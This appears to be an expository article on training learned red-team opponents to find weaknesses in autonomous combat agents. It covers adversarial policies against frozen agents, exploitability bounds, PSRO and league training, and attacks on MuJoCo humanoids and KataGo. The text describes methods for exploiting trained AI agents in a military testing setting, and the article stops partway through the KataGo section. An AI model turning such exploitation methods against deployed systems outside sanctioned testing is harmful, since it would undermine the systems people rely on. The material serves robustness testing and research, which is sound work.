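# Learned opponents as automated red teams in combat simulation

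## Combat simulators, scripted threats and learned opponents

In the military, a "red team" is a group that plays the enemy to find its own side's weak points. In automated red teaming in combat simulation, a learning algorithm takes over most of that role. Engineers test an autonomous combat system by training a second program to defeat it in simulated fights, then study how the system lost. The system under test, typically software that flies a drone or a fighter aircraft, takes the blue side. The program that learns to beat it takes the red side and is called a *learned opponent*. The older alternative is a *scripted opponent*, a simulated enemy that follows rules written by people.

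Most of the public examples come from air combat. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted the Google Scholar titles containing both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning", which is learning by trial and reward. They found three for 2017 and 48 for 2023. They also note that the US Air Force aims to field more than a thousand autonomous drones to fly with crewed fighters. Such aircraft have to be tested to find out how they fail, and much of that testing will happen in simulators, because live sorties are expensive and real enemies are not available for tests.

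### What the simulator computes

A combat simulator is a program that tracks the state of every vehicle, sensor and weapon in a fight and updates it in time steps. At each step it calculates where everything has moved, what each side can detect, what the weapons have done, and whether anyone has won.

JSBSim, an open-source flight model, handles only movement. According to *Equations of motion*, a chapter of JSBSim's manual, the core purpose of such a model is to track a craft's path given the forces and moments (turning forces) that act on it. *FGFDMExec.h* (Berndt, 2017), the source file that schedules each step, sets the order of work. The program first moves the aircraft to its new position and attitude. It then looks up the atmosphere and wind, runs the flight controls, updates the aircraft's mass and centre of gravity, and computes thrust and aerodynamic forces. The mass has to be updated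 before the moments are computed because moments depend on the centre of gravity. The program computes accelerations near the end, and the next step turns them into movement. The default step is 1/120 of a second (JSBSim, 2017), or 7,200 steps per minute of flight. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) models an F-16 with only 13 equations: three each for forces, moments, kinematics and position, and one for engine lag.

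Researchers write the code for sensors, weapons and scoring around the flight model, and they often simplify it. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire compare, eight run on JSBSim and half use no radar. Many set-ups without radar give each agent the enemy's true position. Other studies use simple radar models. One gives the aircraft a forward-facing radar whose error grows with distance, and another gives it a radar that reaches 20 nautical miles within a cone. Better models are hard to build in public research because the performance of military radars is usually secret.

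AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, covers the whole list. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) manages it and, according to DSIAC (2023), a US Defense Department information centre, gives it free to government agencies and eligible defence companies. An analyst builds each aircraft, ship or missile site from a mover, sensors, weapons, communications, and processors that hold its behaviour. According to AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), each part can be modelled as anything from detailed physics to a simple effect, and the framework can represent what a system perceives separately from what is true, which allows for the fog of war. *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems* (Kamrud, 2015), a US Air Force thesis, gives the example of an "expert" simulated pilot that can keep track of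 16 threats and refresh each of them every five seconds. The term "time step" fits AFSIM only loosely because it is a discrete-event simulator, which keeps a queue of events, such as the next radar look, and jumps from one to the next.

Weapon models vary just as widely. Some simulators model the missile's flight to its target under a guidance law, while others draw a hit or a miss from a kill probability. The scoring rule then determines when the fight ends and who wins. It also shapes how a learning agent fights, because the agent will pursue exactly what the rule rewards.

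### How a scripted opponent chooses

Developers usually interview experts, draw up a conceptual model of what the experts said, and then program it as a set of rules, as Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) describe in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. The work is slow, and knowledge can be lost at each handover.

Many of these rule sets take the form of a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram with actions at its tips and control nodes above them. Kamrud wrote four behaviours for a defending fighter. Under a control node called a selector, which tries its branches in order until one of them applies, they could run like this:

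1. If fuel is below the threshold, fly back to base.
2. If an enemy is in range and the radar track is good enough, fire the best available weapon.
3. If there is a known enemy, pursue the one with the highest priority.
4. Otherwise, follow the patrol route.

At regular intervals the program sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root of the tree. Each branch it reaches returns success, failure or "running". If a branch returns failure, the tick moves to the next one; otherwise the search ends. So a fighter with plenty of fuel and no enemy in sight patrols (line 4) until a contact appears and line 3 takes over.

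The way a program combines such rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. Kamrud tested two versions of his four behaviours in the same scenario. In one, a single behaviour controlled the fighter at a time; in the other, the program merged their outputs, so that a fighter could shoot and pursue at once. Both versions shot down all six attacking aircraft, but the one-at-a-time defenders took 65.2 seconds to react, against 55.2 for the merged version, and lost five of the six targets they were guarding, against three. Firing kept interrupting the pursuit that supplied the accurate track needed for the shot. Kamrud attributes the gap to having written the behaviours with merging in mind, and does not conclude that either design is better in general. Still, an expert who checked the four behaviours one by one could have approved them all and missed the conflict between firing and pursuit.

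Scripts are also repetitive. Gorton and colleagues report that computer-generated enemies in pilot training simulators behave so predictably that instructors take over many of the controls by hand. Human pilots find such enemies dull, and a learning agent that trains against them finds the pattern and may learn little beyond how to beat it.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total, without anyone writing the rules of that behaviour. Four terms describe this set-up, and *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) provides an example in which two simulated F-16s fight two others in a Brazilian Air Force simulator, at distances where missiles decide the outcome.

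The *state* is the situation at a given moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, in this case the relative angles, distances and speed differences between the aircraft. The *action* is the agent's choice of a heading and an airspeed, which the aircraft then holds for about five seconds. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Dantas and colleagues reward the blue team for pointing at red while red points away. A blue–red pair scores +1 if blue's nose points straight at red and red's tail points straight at blue, −1 in the reverse case, and something in between otherwise. The program averages these scores over all pairs and adds a term for speed. The *policy*, nowadays a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is the part that training changes.

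The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a kill 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as a kill now.

Dantas and colleagues replaced only the node for engaging the enemy in the fighter's behaviour tree with a learned policy. Scripts still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. The opponents were also scripted, which the paper lists as a limitation because the policy may overfit to a predictable adversary that does not adapt. This risk is a large part of the case for letting the red side learn too.

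### Freezing blue

With two learners in the same fight, the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning no longer fits. That theory rests on the Markov decision process, in which a single agent acts and the world responds according to fixed probabilities. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that any other agent can then only be a part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A *Markov game*, an idea that goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953, lifts the restriction. In its two-player form it consists of:

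- a set of states s;
- a set of actions for each player, a for red and b for blue;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability that the next state is s′ when red plays a and blue plays b in state s;
- a reward for each player at every step.

The game is *zero-sum* if blue's reward is always the negative of red's. Real combat fits this definition roughly at best, because both sides can lose an aircraft in the same exchange, and someone has to choose the rewards for that outcome.

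Now stop blue from learning. Its policy becomes a *frozen policy*: a fixed rule β(b | s) that gives the probability of each blue action in each state. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, show what follows. Since β no longer changes, red can treat it as part of the world. The new transition rule averages over what blue might do:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ β(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all blue actions b.

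Blue's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. What remains has one agent, one set of actions and fixed probabilities, which is an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard learning algorithm can work on it. Red's objective is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are red's rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the chance in the simulator, in blue's choices and in red's own. A policy that reaches the maximum is a *best response* to this particular blue. (How much a best response gains over the value of the game is blue's exploitability, a matter for game theory.) A policy trained in this way against one frozen opponent is an *adversarial policy*, whether or not it could beat anyone else.

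Red does not need access to blue's internals. Gleave and colleagues give the attacker unlimited chances to play against the victim but no access to its network weights. In practice, if blue has a memory, the reduction is exact only if the state includes that memory's contents. If red works from simulated sensors, it sees only part of the state, which makes learning harder.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen blue is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps learning in the field.

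### The training loop

With blue frozen, the procedure is short enough to write out.

1. Load the blue policy into the simulator and switch off its learning.
2. Give red a starting policy, often a network with random weights.
3. Draw a starting position. Dantas and colleagues, for instance, start the two sides head-on at 25,000 feet, between 20 and 60 nautical miles apart.
4. Play the engagement. At each decision both policies receive their observations and choose actions, and the simulator moves the world forward. A decision that holds for five seconds would span 600 default steps of JSBSim.
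5. Record red's observations, actions and rewards. Gleave and colleagues reward red only at the end, with a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw.
6. Adjust red's network so that actions which led to better results than expected become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in both of these studies that trained the final policies, limits how far the policy can shift in one update.
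7. Return to step 3, many times over and usually in many copies of the simulator at once.
8. Freeze red, play a fresh set of engagements to measure how often it wins, and examine the ones that blue lost.

Gleave and colleagues ran this loop for 20 million time steps per attacker, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims. They repeated it from five random seeds and tested the best attacker over 1,000 games. The repetition is important because learning can stall by chance, so one red's failure to win doesn't show that blue is strong.

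Training time depends mostly on the simulator. Dantas and colleagues ran half a million steps of PPO in six to seven hours, with altitude held constant. Pierron and Lahire cite a JSBSim study in which each type of agent took 18 to 21 days to train.

### Partner, yardstick or red team

The same algorithm serves three purposes, and a result obtained for one of them may be worth little for another.

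A learned opponent used as a training partner is meant to make blue better. In the most common arrangement, *self-play*, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does and nobody has to write a script. Gleave and colleagues attacked victim agents that had trained this way, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. League training extends the idea to a pool of opponents.

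The tester freezes one red policy and runs every blue candidate against it so that the scores are comparable. That policy stops being a fair measure once developers start training against it.

To use a learned opponent as a red team, the tester trains a new red against the one blue that is about to enter service. The useful result is a set of engagements that blue lost, with the reasons it lost, even if red flies badly by any other standard. A ranking of blue against its rivals, such as the AlphaDogfight Trials produced for dogfighting agents in 2020, is no substitute for these engagements.

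Testers also search for failures without a learned opponent, by varying the weather, sensor noise or starting positions. These conditions are fixed for each fight, whatever blue does. A learned opponent chooses its actions at every step in response to blue, so over a minute it can steer blue into a situation that no list of starting conditions contains.

A related technique, *domain randomisation*, randomly varies the simulator's physics and conditions during training so that a policy does not come to depend on one setting. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier work that takes a middle approach, in which an adversary pushes on a robot or changes the friction under it while the robot is learning.

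### Reading a red win

If a learned red opponent beats blue in nine engagements out of ten, how much the tester has learned depends on what a scripted threat would have found. If a competent analyst could have produced the same defeats with AFSIM in a free week, training the opponent took more resources than necessary. The evidence therefore has to show what learned opponents find that scripted ones miss.

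It also has to show how often the wins depend on errors in the simulator, because Red's objective does not include realism. If a missile model has a blind spot that no real missile shares, flying through it earns the same reward as a sound tactic. The result is a *simulator exploit*, a winning behaviour that would fail in reality. Half of the studies in Pierron and Lahire's comparison use no radar, which leaves plenty of room for such behaviour.

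It is unclear how closely a learned opponent resembles a thinking enemy. Red has trained against this exact blue, unchanged, perhaps millions of times, which no real adversary will have done. But red's behavior is not shaped by doctrine manuals or fear of death, and it cannot change its plan in response to anything the simulator leaves out.

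## What game theory says a learned opponent can prove

Training a red policy against a frozen blue policy produces a win rate. To interpret it, a tester needs to know how much a perfect blue would have conceded and how far the trained red falls short of the best possible red. Game theory defines both quantities exactly, and the definitions show why a winning red is much stronger evidence than a losing one.

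### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Let u(π, β) be red's average score when red flies policy π and blue flies policy β, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Blue gets the rest, 1 − u, so the game is in effect zero-sum. A best response to β then satisfies

u(BR(β), β) = max_π u(π, β).

A cautious blue would choose the β that keeps this maximum as low as possible, and a cautious red can make the same calculation from its own side. If each side may also pick at random among several policies, the two calculations arrive at the same number:

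min_β max_π u(π, β) = max_π min_β u(π, β) = v.

The number v is the *value of the game*. A pair of policies that attains it is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In a duel between identical aircraft from even starting positions, v is 0.5.

*Exploitability* is what a best response wins beyond that value:

e(β) = max_π u(π, β) − v.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), defines it this way. It is never negative and is zero only for an equilibrium policy.

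Equilibrium play is defensive. It secures blue's share against any red, but *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that it can win less than a best response would against a fixed, flawed opponent. So a blue built to beat a set of scripted threats may well score higher against them than an equilibrium blue would, yet be much easier for other reds to beat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have merely learned those opponents' quirks.

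### A lower bound

A computer can find the exact best response in a small game by working through every possible course of play. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) did this for a simplified poker and for a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. The calculation was already infeasible with thirteen cards, and a combat simulator is vastly larger.

What a tester has instead is a trained red, π̂. Since π̂ is one of the policies over which the maximum runs,

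u(π̂, β) − v ≤ e(β).

The trained red's result is therefore a lower bound on blue's exploitability. If π̂ wins an even duel 90 per cent of the time, blue's exploitability is at least 0.4, and no later experiment in the same simulator can lower that bound. But if π̂ wins only 50 per cent of the time, the exploitability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Blue may be sound, or red may have missed a weakness because its training stalled, its network was too small, or its reward encouraged the wrong behaviour.

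Researchers tighten the bound by attacking more than once. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the best score, because a weak attacker understates what an adversary could gain. Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO attackers for each side, played 100,000 games with each, and took the highest result. They call it a "budgeted lower bound" and compare it only with results that cost the same search effort. (With fewer games per attacker, a tester should replay the winner on fresh ones, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.)

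A "win" in this argument means a win *rate* above v. An engineer may learn a lot from a recording of one lost engagement, but the loss doesn't show that blue is exploitable, because even a perfect blue would lose half its duels against a copy of itself.

Suppose that red plays 300 games and wins none. If its true chance of winning each game were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. So the test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a loss rate for blue above roughly 1 per cent. In general, n games without a blue loss give a bound of about 3/n. This is a respectable figure for a safety case, but it applies only to games against this red from these starting positions. Three thousand games without a blue loss would cut the bound to 0.1 per cent but would not narrow the gap between π̂ and a true best response. A different red might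 win most of its games, as attackers did against superhuman Go programs.

### Policies that beat one another in a circle

In many games, strength doesn't fall on a single scale, so a tester can't avoid all this by ranking the available reds and testing blue against the strongest.

Take three policies. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that the policy in the row wins:

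| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Strategies that beat one another in a circle like this are *non-transitive*. The value of the game is 0.5, and each policy has an opponent that beats it 80 per cent of the time, so each policy's exploitability is 0.3.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, cannot represent this. Elo gives every player one number, R, and predicts that A beats B with probability

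1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After a round robin, all three policies have won half their games. Their ratings are therefore equal, so the formula predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points. Playing more games won't reduce the error, because it comes from giving each player a single rating.

If a pilot picks A, B or C at random with equal probability before each sortie, an enemy flying any one of the three wins (50 + 80 + 20)/3 = 50 per cent of the time. The equal mixture therefore has an exploitability of zero against these three policies. A fourth policy might still beat it, and so might a red that recognises from the first few turns which of the three it is facing.

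An agent's rating also depends on the make-up of the test pool. If a pool contains eight copies of B, one A and one C, and every agent plays every other, A wins an average of (8 × 80 + 20)/9, or 73 per cent, of its games, and C wins (8 × 20 + 80)/9, or 27 per cent. Elo ratings fitted to these results put A more than 300 points above C, which implies that A should win over 85 per cent of their games against each other, but A wins only 20 per cent. A tester who used these ratings to find a tough opponent for A would discard C as the weakest agent in the pool, even though C is the only one that usually beats A.

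Such pools arise easily, for instance when a developer saves a checkpoint every few hours and most of the checkpoints fight alike. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a second copy of scissors in rock, paper, scissors to show how duplicates change the results table without adding anything to the game. An earlier paper from the same group at DeepMind, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), proposed correcting for duplicates by weighting the opponents by an equilibrium of the table instead of equally. The eight copies of B then share one third of the weight, and all ten agents score 50 per cent.

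Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the *transitive* part, each policy has a rating, and the result is the difference between the ratings. In the *cyclic* part, each policy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents. Few games are purely one or the other, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of air combat is cyclic. Testing against a finite set of opponents can't determine this either because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, a policy that looks dominated may always belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

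In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful. They argued that games people find worth playing have the shape of a top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that level. The top is widest among middling players, whose styles counter one another in long cycles, and it narrows towards the tip, where few viable strategies remain. If so, a training pool with enough variety can climb past the middle, and the cycles matter less and less. But a developer has to know how close to the tip an agent is, and can't judge that from its record against other middling agents.

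### From self-play to leagues

Cycles explain why self-play can run for a long time without overall progress. If training starts with B, the successor trained to beat it is A, the successor to A is C, and the successor to C is B again. Each step improves the win rate against the current opponent from 50 to 80 per cent, yet after three steps training is back where it started.

Something similar happened with drones in *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a pursuer to keep an evader in its field of view while the evader learned to slip out of it. By the end of two training runs, the pursuer kept its current partner in view 91 and 79 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent at the start. Against a fixed evader saved after 10,000 updates, the same pursuers' rates peaked at 73 and 71 per cent, then fell to 54 and 43 per cent by the end, a decline that results against the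 training partners alone would have hidden.

The usual fix is to keep training against old opponents. In *fictitious self-play*, the learner trains against all earlier versions of the opponent, drawn with equal probability. In the three-policy game, A is the best reply to a history that contains only B, and it remains so until A makes up more than two-thirds of the history, when C becomes the best reply. The three policies' shares of the history then rise and fall in turn by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching one-third each. In two-player zero-sum games, the idealised procedure, fictitious play, converges to an equilibrium, but *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that this can be very slow when there are many strategies.

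*Prioritised* fictitious self-play spends more of the training on opponents that still cause trouble. In Tang and colleagues' version, the chance of drawing frozen opponent i from a pool of K is

p_i = 0.9 × f_i / Σ_j f_j + 0.1 / K,

where f_i is the learner's recent failure rate against that opponent. A learner that plays like A and trains against frozen copies of C, A and B fails 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. It would meet them in about 51, 33 and 15 per cent of its games. The second term keeps every old opponent in rotation, so that the learner doesn't forget how to beat it.

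Neither scheme is necessarily better than plain self-play. When Tang and colleagues gave each method the same training budget, plain self-play produced the best average results for both pursuer and evader, though they ran each method only twice for this comparison.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, brought these schemes together in one algorithm, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). For a red and a blue side it runs as follows:

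1. Give each side a set containing one policy, such as random play.
2. Simulate every red policy against every blue policy and enter the average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side picks a row or a column, and compute a mixture over each side's set.
4. Train a new red policy by reinforcement learning against blue policies drawn from blue's mixture, one per engagement. Train a new blue policy against red's mixture in the same way.
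5. Add both newcomers to their sets and simulate the missing entries in the table.
6. Go back to step 3, until the newcomers gain nothing against the mixtures or the budget runs out.

The mixture chosen in step 3 determines which method PSRO becomes. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, PSRO is a chain of best responses, much like self-play. Equal weights give fictitious play, and an equilibrium of the table gives an older method, the double oracle algorithm. On the three-policy game, the equilibrium version starts from B and adds A. The equilibrium of that pair is A alone, so it adds C. The equilibrium is then one-third each, and no new policy can gain anything against that mixture.

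With exact best responses, the double oracle algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case, such as rock, paper, scissors, it has to list every strategy first, and no one can list every way to fly a fighter. They also warn that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures may cope badly with situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so they require every policy in the set to have some weight. This matters for a red team because an unorthodox enemy may lead blue into those situations.

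Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, because each entry requires simulated games. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) ran twelve rounds of PSRO while simulating only 5 per cent of the entries each time it built the table. One test game was Blotto, in which two commanders divide troops among battlefields. Each side had only 21 strategies, so the remaining exploitability could be calculated exactly. It was 0.293 when the simulations were spread evenly over the table, and 0.082 with the paper's own method for estimating the unsimulated entries.

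League training, the best-known relative of PSRO, comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Ding describes three kinds of agent in it. *Main agents* train against themselves and everything in the pool. *League exploiters* look for weaknesses shared by the whole pool. *Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents, so they are in effect a red team inside the training process. Air-combat researchers have since built their own leagues.

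### Fresh exploiters against league and PSRO policies

Ding's thesis directly tests whether the main agents of a league that already contains exploiters can withstand a new one. The test, first published as a conference paper in 2024, used the fighting game Street Fighter II. Agents learned from screen images, and both sides played the same character. The experimenters took the highest-rated policy from each training method, froze it, and trained a new PPO attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. They repeated this with three random seeds.

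| Training method | Training steps, millions (left / right player) | Best Elo (left / right) | New attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

An unexploitable policy would have held the attacker to 50 per cent. The league's left-hand player used about fourteen times as many training steps as the independent learner and gained 600 Elo points, but the new attacker's win rate fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. With three seeds, a difference that small is not meaningful. A policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99 per cent of the time, so the multi-agent methods added a little robustness at most. People could also beat the trained agents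 fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

Nothing inside the league showed this. At one stage of training, the left-hand main agent had a high win rate against every right-hand agent except its own counterpart, so a developer who stopped at that stage would have reported that the agent was dominant.

Street Fighter from raw pixels is a hard case, and league training has done better elsewhere. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies six agents that share a resource while a free-rider tries to take more than its share. On a scale where a group without protection scores 6, the learned free-rider reached between 1.90 and 2.24 against agents trained with one fixed adversary, and between 1.20 and 1.51 against agents from a PSRO-style league. This clear reduction is a good reason to train blue in a league, but it is still necessary to attack blue again afterwards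 with a red that the league has never contained.

Matches between candidates cannot replace that attack. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) compared two versions of an agent for competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time and part of each team is hidden. Both versions used the same network, but one computed an approximate equilibrium at every turn and the other used a common search method that doesn't. Over 2,048 games they were nearly level, at 51.7 to 48.3 per cent. Yu then tested each version against an attacker that could see the agent's move probabilities and the hidden part of the game. The attacker won 83.6 per cent of its games against the common search method and 49.6 per cent against the equilibrium version. The network came from a single training run, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance in the games.

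Holeček and Lisý also found this in thirteen-card Goofspiel. Trained attackers gained about half as much against the policies from their new method as against those from the best rival method (0.17 against 0.36, summed over both seats), but win rates in direct matches showed no difference. A competition between two blue systems could easily end in a tie even if one were much easier to exploit than the other.

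### Hidden information, more sides and unequal forces

The argument so far assumes a game with two sides, opposite interests and a known value. Real engagements break these assumptions in several ways, each of which weakens a different part of the argument.

With hidden information, a best response is harder to learn because it must account for everything red has observed and what blue is likely to have seen, so a failed attack proves even less. Hidden information also makes predictability a weakness. Yu notes that in Pokémon a shielding move is wasted if the opponent aims elsewhere, so good play has to be partly random. A blue that always reacts to a radar warning with the same turn has the same weakness.

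There is a less obvious difficulty with what red is allowed to see. The lower bound holds only if π̂ is a policy that a real enemy could fly. If the simulator hands red blue's true position, as many air-combat set-ups do, red is playing an easier game, and its wins don't establish a weakness in the real one. A *failure* by such a privileged red is better evidence than usual. Yu's attacker knew far more than any human opponent could and still only broke even against the equilibrium version. (It was a "local" best response, a kind of attacker that doesn't plan the whole battle, so a more patient one might do better.)

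When a fight has a third side, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees anything to the player who adopts it. The other two players can change their behaviour together, and policies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Lanctot and colleagues warn that best responses to one equilibrium may overfit to it. The PSRO table also grows from K² entries to K³. Researchers can still freeze all players but one and train an attacker for the remaining seat. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this in three-player Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Its attackers gained about 1.0 units per game against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. These figures measure what one deviating player can gain, not what two could gain by working together. A fight between two formations remains a two-sided game if each formation has a single program flying all its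 aircraft with shared information. If the aircraft lose contact and decide separately, it becomes a team game, which the simple two-sided theory doesn't cover.

Real combat is also not strictly zero-sum, so there may be no single value v to subtract, and researchers have to choose a baseline. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) subtracts what a reference strategy would have earned against the same policy. In most of its games, that reference is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A different reference would give a different exploitability for the same policy.

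Unequal forces leave the definitions intact but hide v. If four red fighters beat two blue ones in 70 per cent of engagements, blue may be badly flawed, or it may be doing as well as any pilot could. One way round this is to attack both sides. Take blue's policy β and some red policy π₀, and train a new opponent against each. The difference

max_π u(π, β) − min_β′ u(π₀, β′)

is the sum of the two exploitabilities, and v has dropped out. Say the new red beats β 70 per cent of the time, and the new blue holds π₀ to 55. Then β and π₀ together give away at least 15 points, although the tester can't tell how much of that is blue's share.

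*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) shows how little such a measurement can reveal when the policies are weak. It set 25 simulated drones against six air-defence assets and treated the game as zero-sum so that the payoff table could be solved, although the two sides' interests were not exactly opposed. Jiang trained red attackers against a blue from PSRO and a blue trained only against a scripted red. Exploitability was close to zero for both, with no reliable difference between them. But the full PSRO system completed its mission in at most 1 per cent of the runs, so an attacker probably had very little success to take away.

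## Experiments in which trained attackers beat strong agents

The idea of an adversarial policy rests mainly on two groups of experiments. In the first, simulated humanoid robots lost to opponents that lay on the floor. In the second, the strongest publicly available Go program lost almost every game to an attacker that beginners could beat. Both teams froze a strong agent and trained an attacker against it, using a fraction of the training the agent had received.

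### The blocker that never stood up

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that researchers at OpenAI had trained and released. These agents had learned by self-play, over 680 to 1,360 million time steps, to compete one-on-one in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In two sumo games, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants", the last player standing wins. Every agent observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

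In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker from the original self-play training stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The attacker stopped it in 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Nobody knows the value of this game because the two sides have different tasks, but the combined shortfall of the runner and the ordinary blocker from optimal play must be at least 86 − 47 = 39 percentage points, so self-play had left them far from equilibrium.

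Maybe the runner had just never seen a body on the floor, and any strange opponent would have upset it. Gleave and colleagues checked this with one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force at all. Each won less than 1 per cent of its games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough. (In Kick and Defend the same two opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of their games. Some of the attackers' success there may have needed no learning.)

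An analyst would probably not script an opponent to lie down in front of the runner. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) notes that such attackers don't look like challenging opponents to humans and that the failures they expose would be difficult to find by hand.

The attack did not work equally well against every victim. In humanoid sumo an attacker loses if it lies down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims the kneeling attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, which was less than ordinary opponents managed. It also did poorly in the ant version. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of what it observes. A humanoid attacker's joints account for 24 of the numbers its victim observes,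 and an ant's for 15. But an ant is also harder to topple because it has four legs rather than two, which could explain the difference. If Gleave and colleagues are right, dogfighting agents should be somewhat harder to confuse, because an agent that observes only the enemy's position, velocity and attitude receives about nine numbers that the enemy controls.

### The masking test

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues blinded it to the blocker's position by replacing that observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left the runner's network and the attacker unchanged. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

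| | Runner that sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

As expected, the mask makes the runner do worse against an ordinary blocker. Against the attacker, however, the runner goes from losing 86 per cent of its games to winning 99 per cent. Masking would not have helped if the attacker had been winning by getting in the way. The attacker was winning because the runner's network responded to its posture with bad movements. Recordings of the network's internal activity support this explanation, as the attacker pushed that activity slightly further from its normal range than random flailing did.

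The test explains only this attacker's wins. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against this attacker, they trained a new attacker, which won by lying where the runner would trip over it.

An engineer could use the method to diagnose a lost air engagement. The engineer would replace one of blue's inputs with a typical value, replay the fight against the same red, and see whether blue recovers. If it does, the fault lies in how blue reacts to that input, and a faster aircraft or a better missile would not have fixed it.

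### An attack on KataGo

The humanoids were good for their time but not superhuman, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, score points for the territory they surround, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a tree search to look ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

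The training procedure is called *victim-play*. Unlike in self-play, the attacker learns only from its own side of each game, because the aim is to beat the frozen KataGo rather than to imitate it.

The attacker also searches ahead, but an ordinary game-tree search of this kind models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searcher would, which KataGo does not. The modified search therefore uses KataGo's own network to choose the move at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This is a slight simplification, because the real KataGo searches before it moves. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the finished KataGo and learn little, so training started against an early saved version without search and moved on to stronger ones.

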